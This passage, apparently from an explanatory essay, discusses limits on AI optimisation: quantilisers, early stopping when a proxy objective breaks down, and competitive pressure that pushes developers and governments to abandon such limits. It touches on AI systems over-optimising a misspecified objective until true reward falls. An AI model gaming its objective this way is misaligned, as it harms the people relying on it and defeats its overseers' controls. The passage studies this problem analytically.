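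A quantiliser avoids part of this problem because its guarantee depends on how often the base distribution leads to disaster, not on where the objective breaks down. People could estimate that frequency from experience for familiar tasks, but would again have to guess for a task that nobody has attempted.

Any effective limit also has an immediate drawback for developers, whereas the harm it prevents may be rare and uncertain. In the experiments on early stopping, a developer who ignored the rule would often have done better, since most runs showed no fall in true reward. Maier and colleagues note that leading AI companies are pursuing systems that act more independently because such systems have economic, scientific and military potential. A company that holds its system back may lose customers to a rival that doesn't, and a government may worry about falling behind another country.

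A limit on optimisation protects people only from the machines it applies to. One developer's quantiliser doesn't restrain another's maximiser, so every developer able to build a dangerous machine would have to accept some limit. The first to abandon its limit would probably get better results for a while, which would make it harder for the others to keep theirs.
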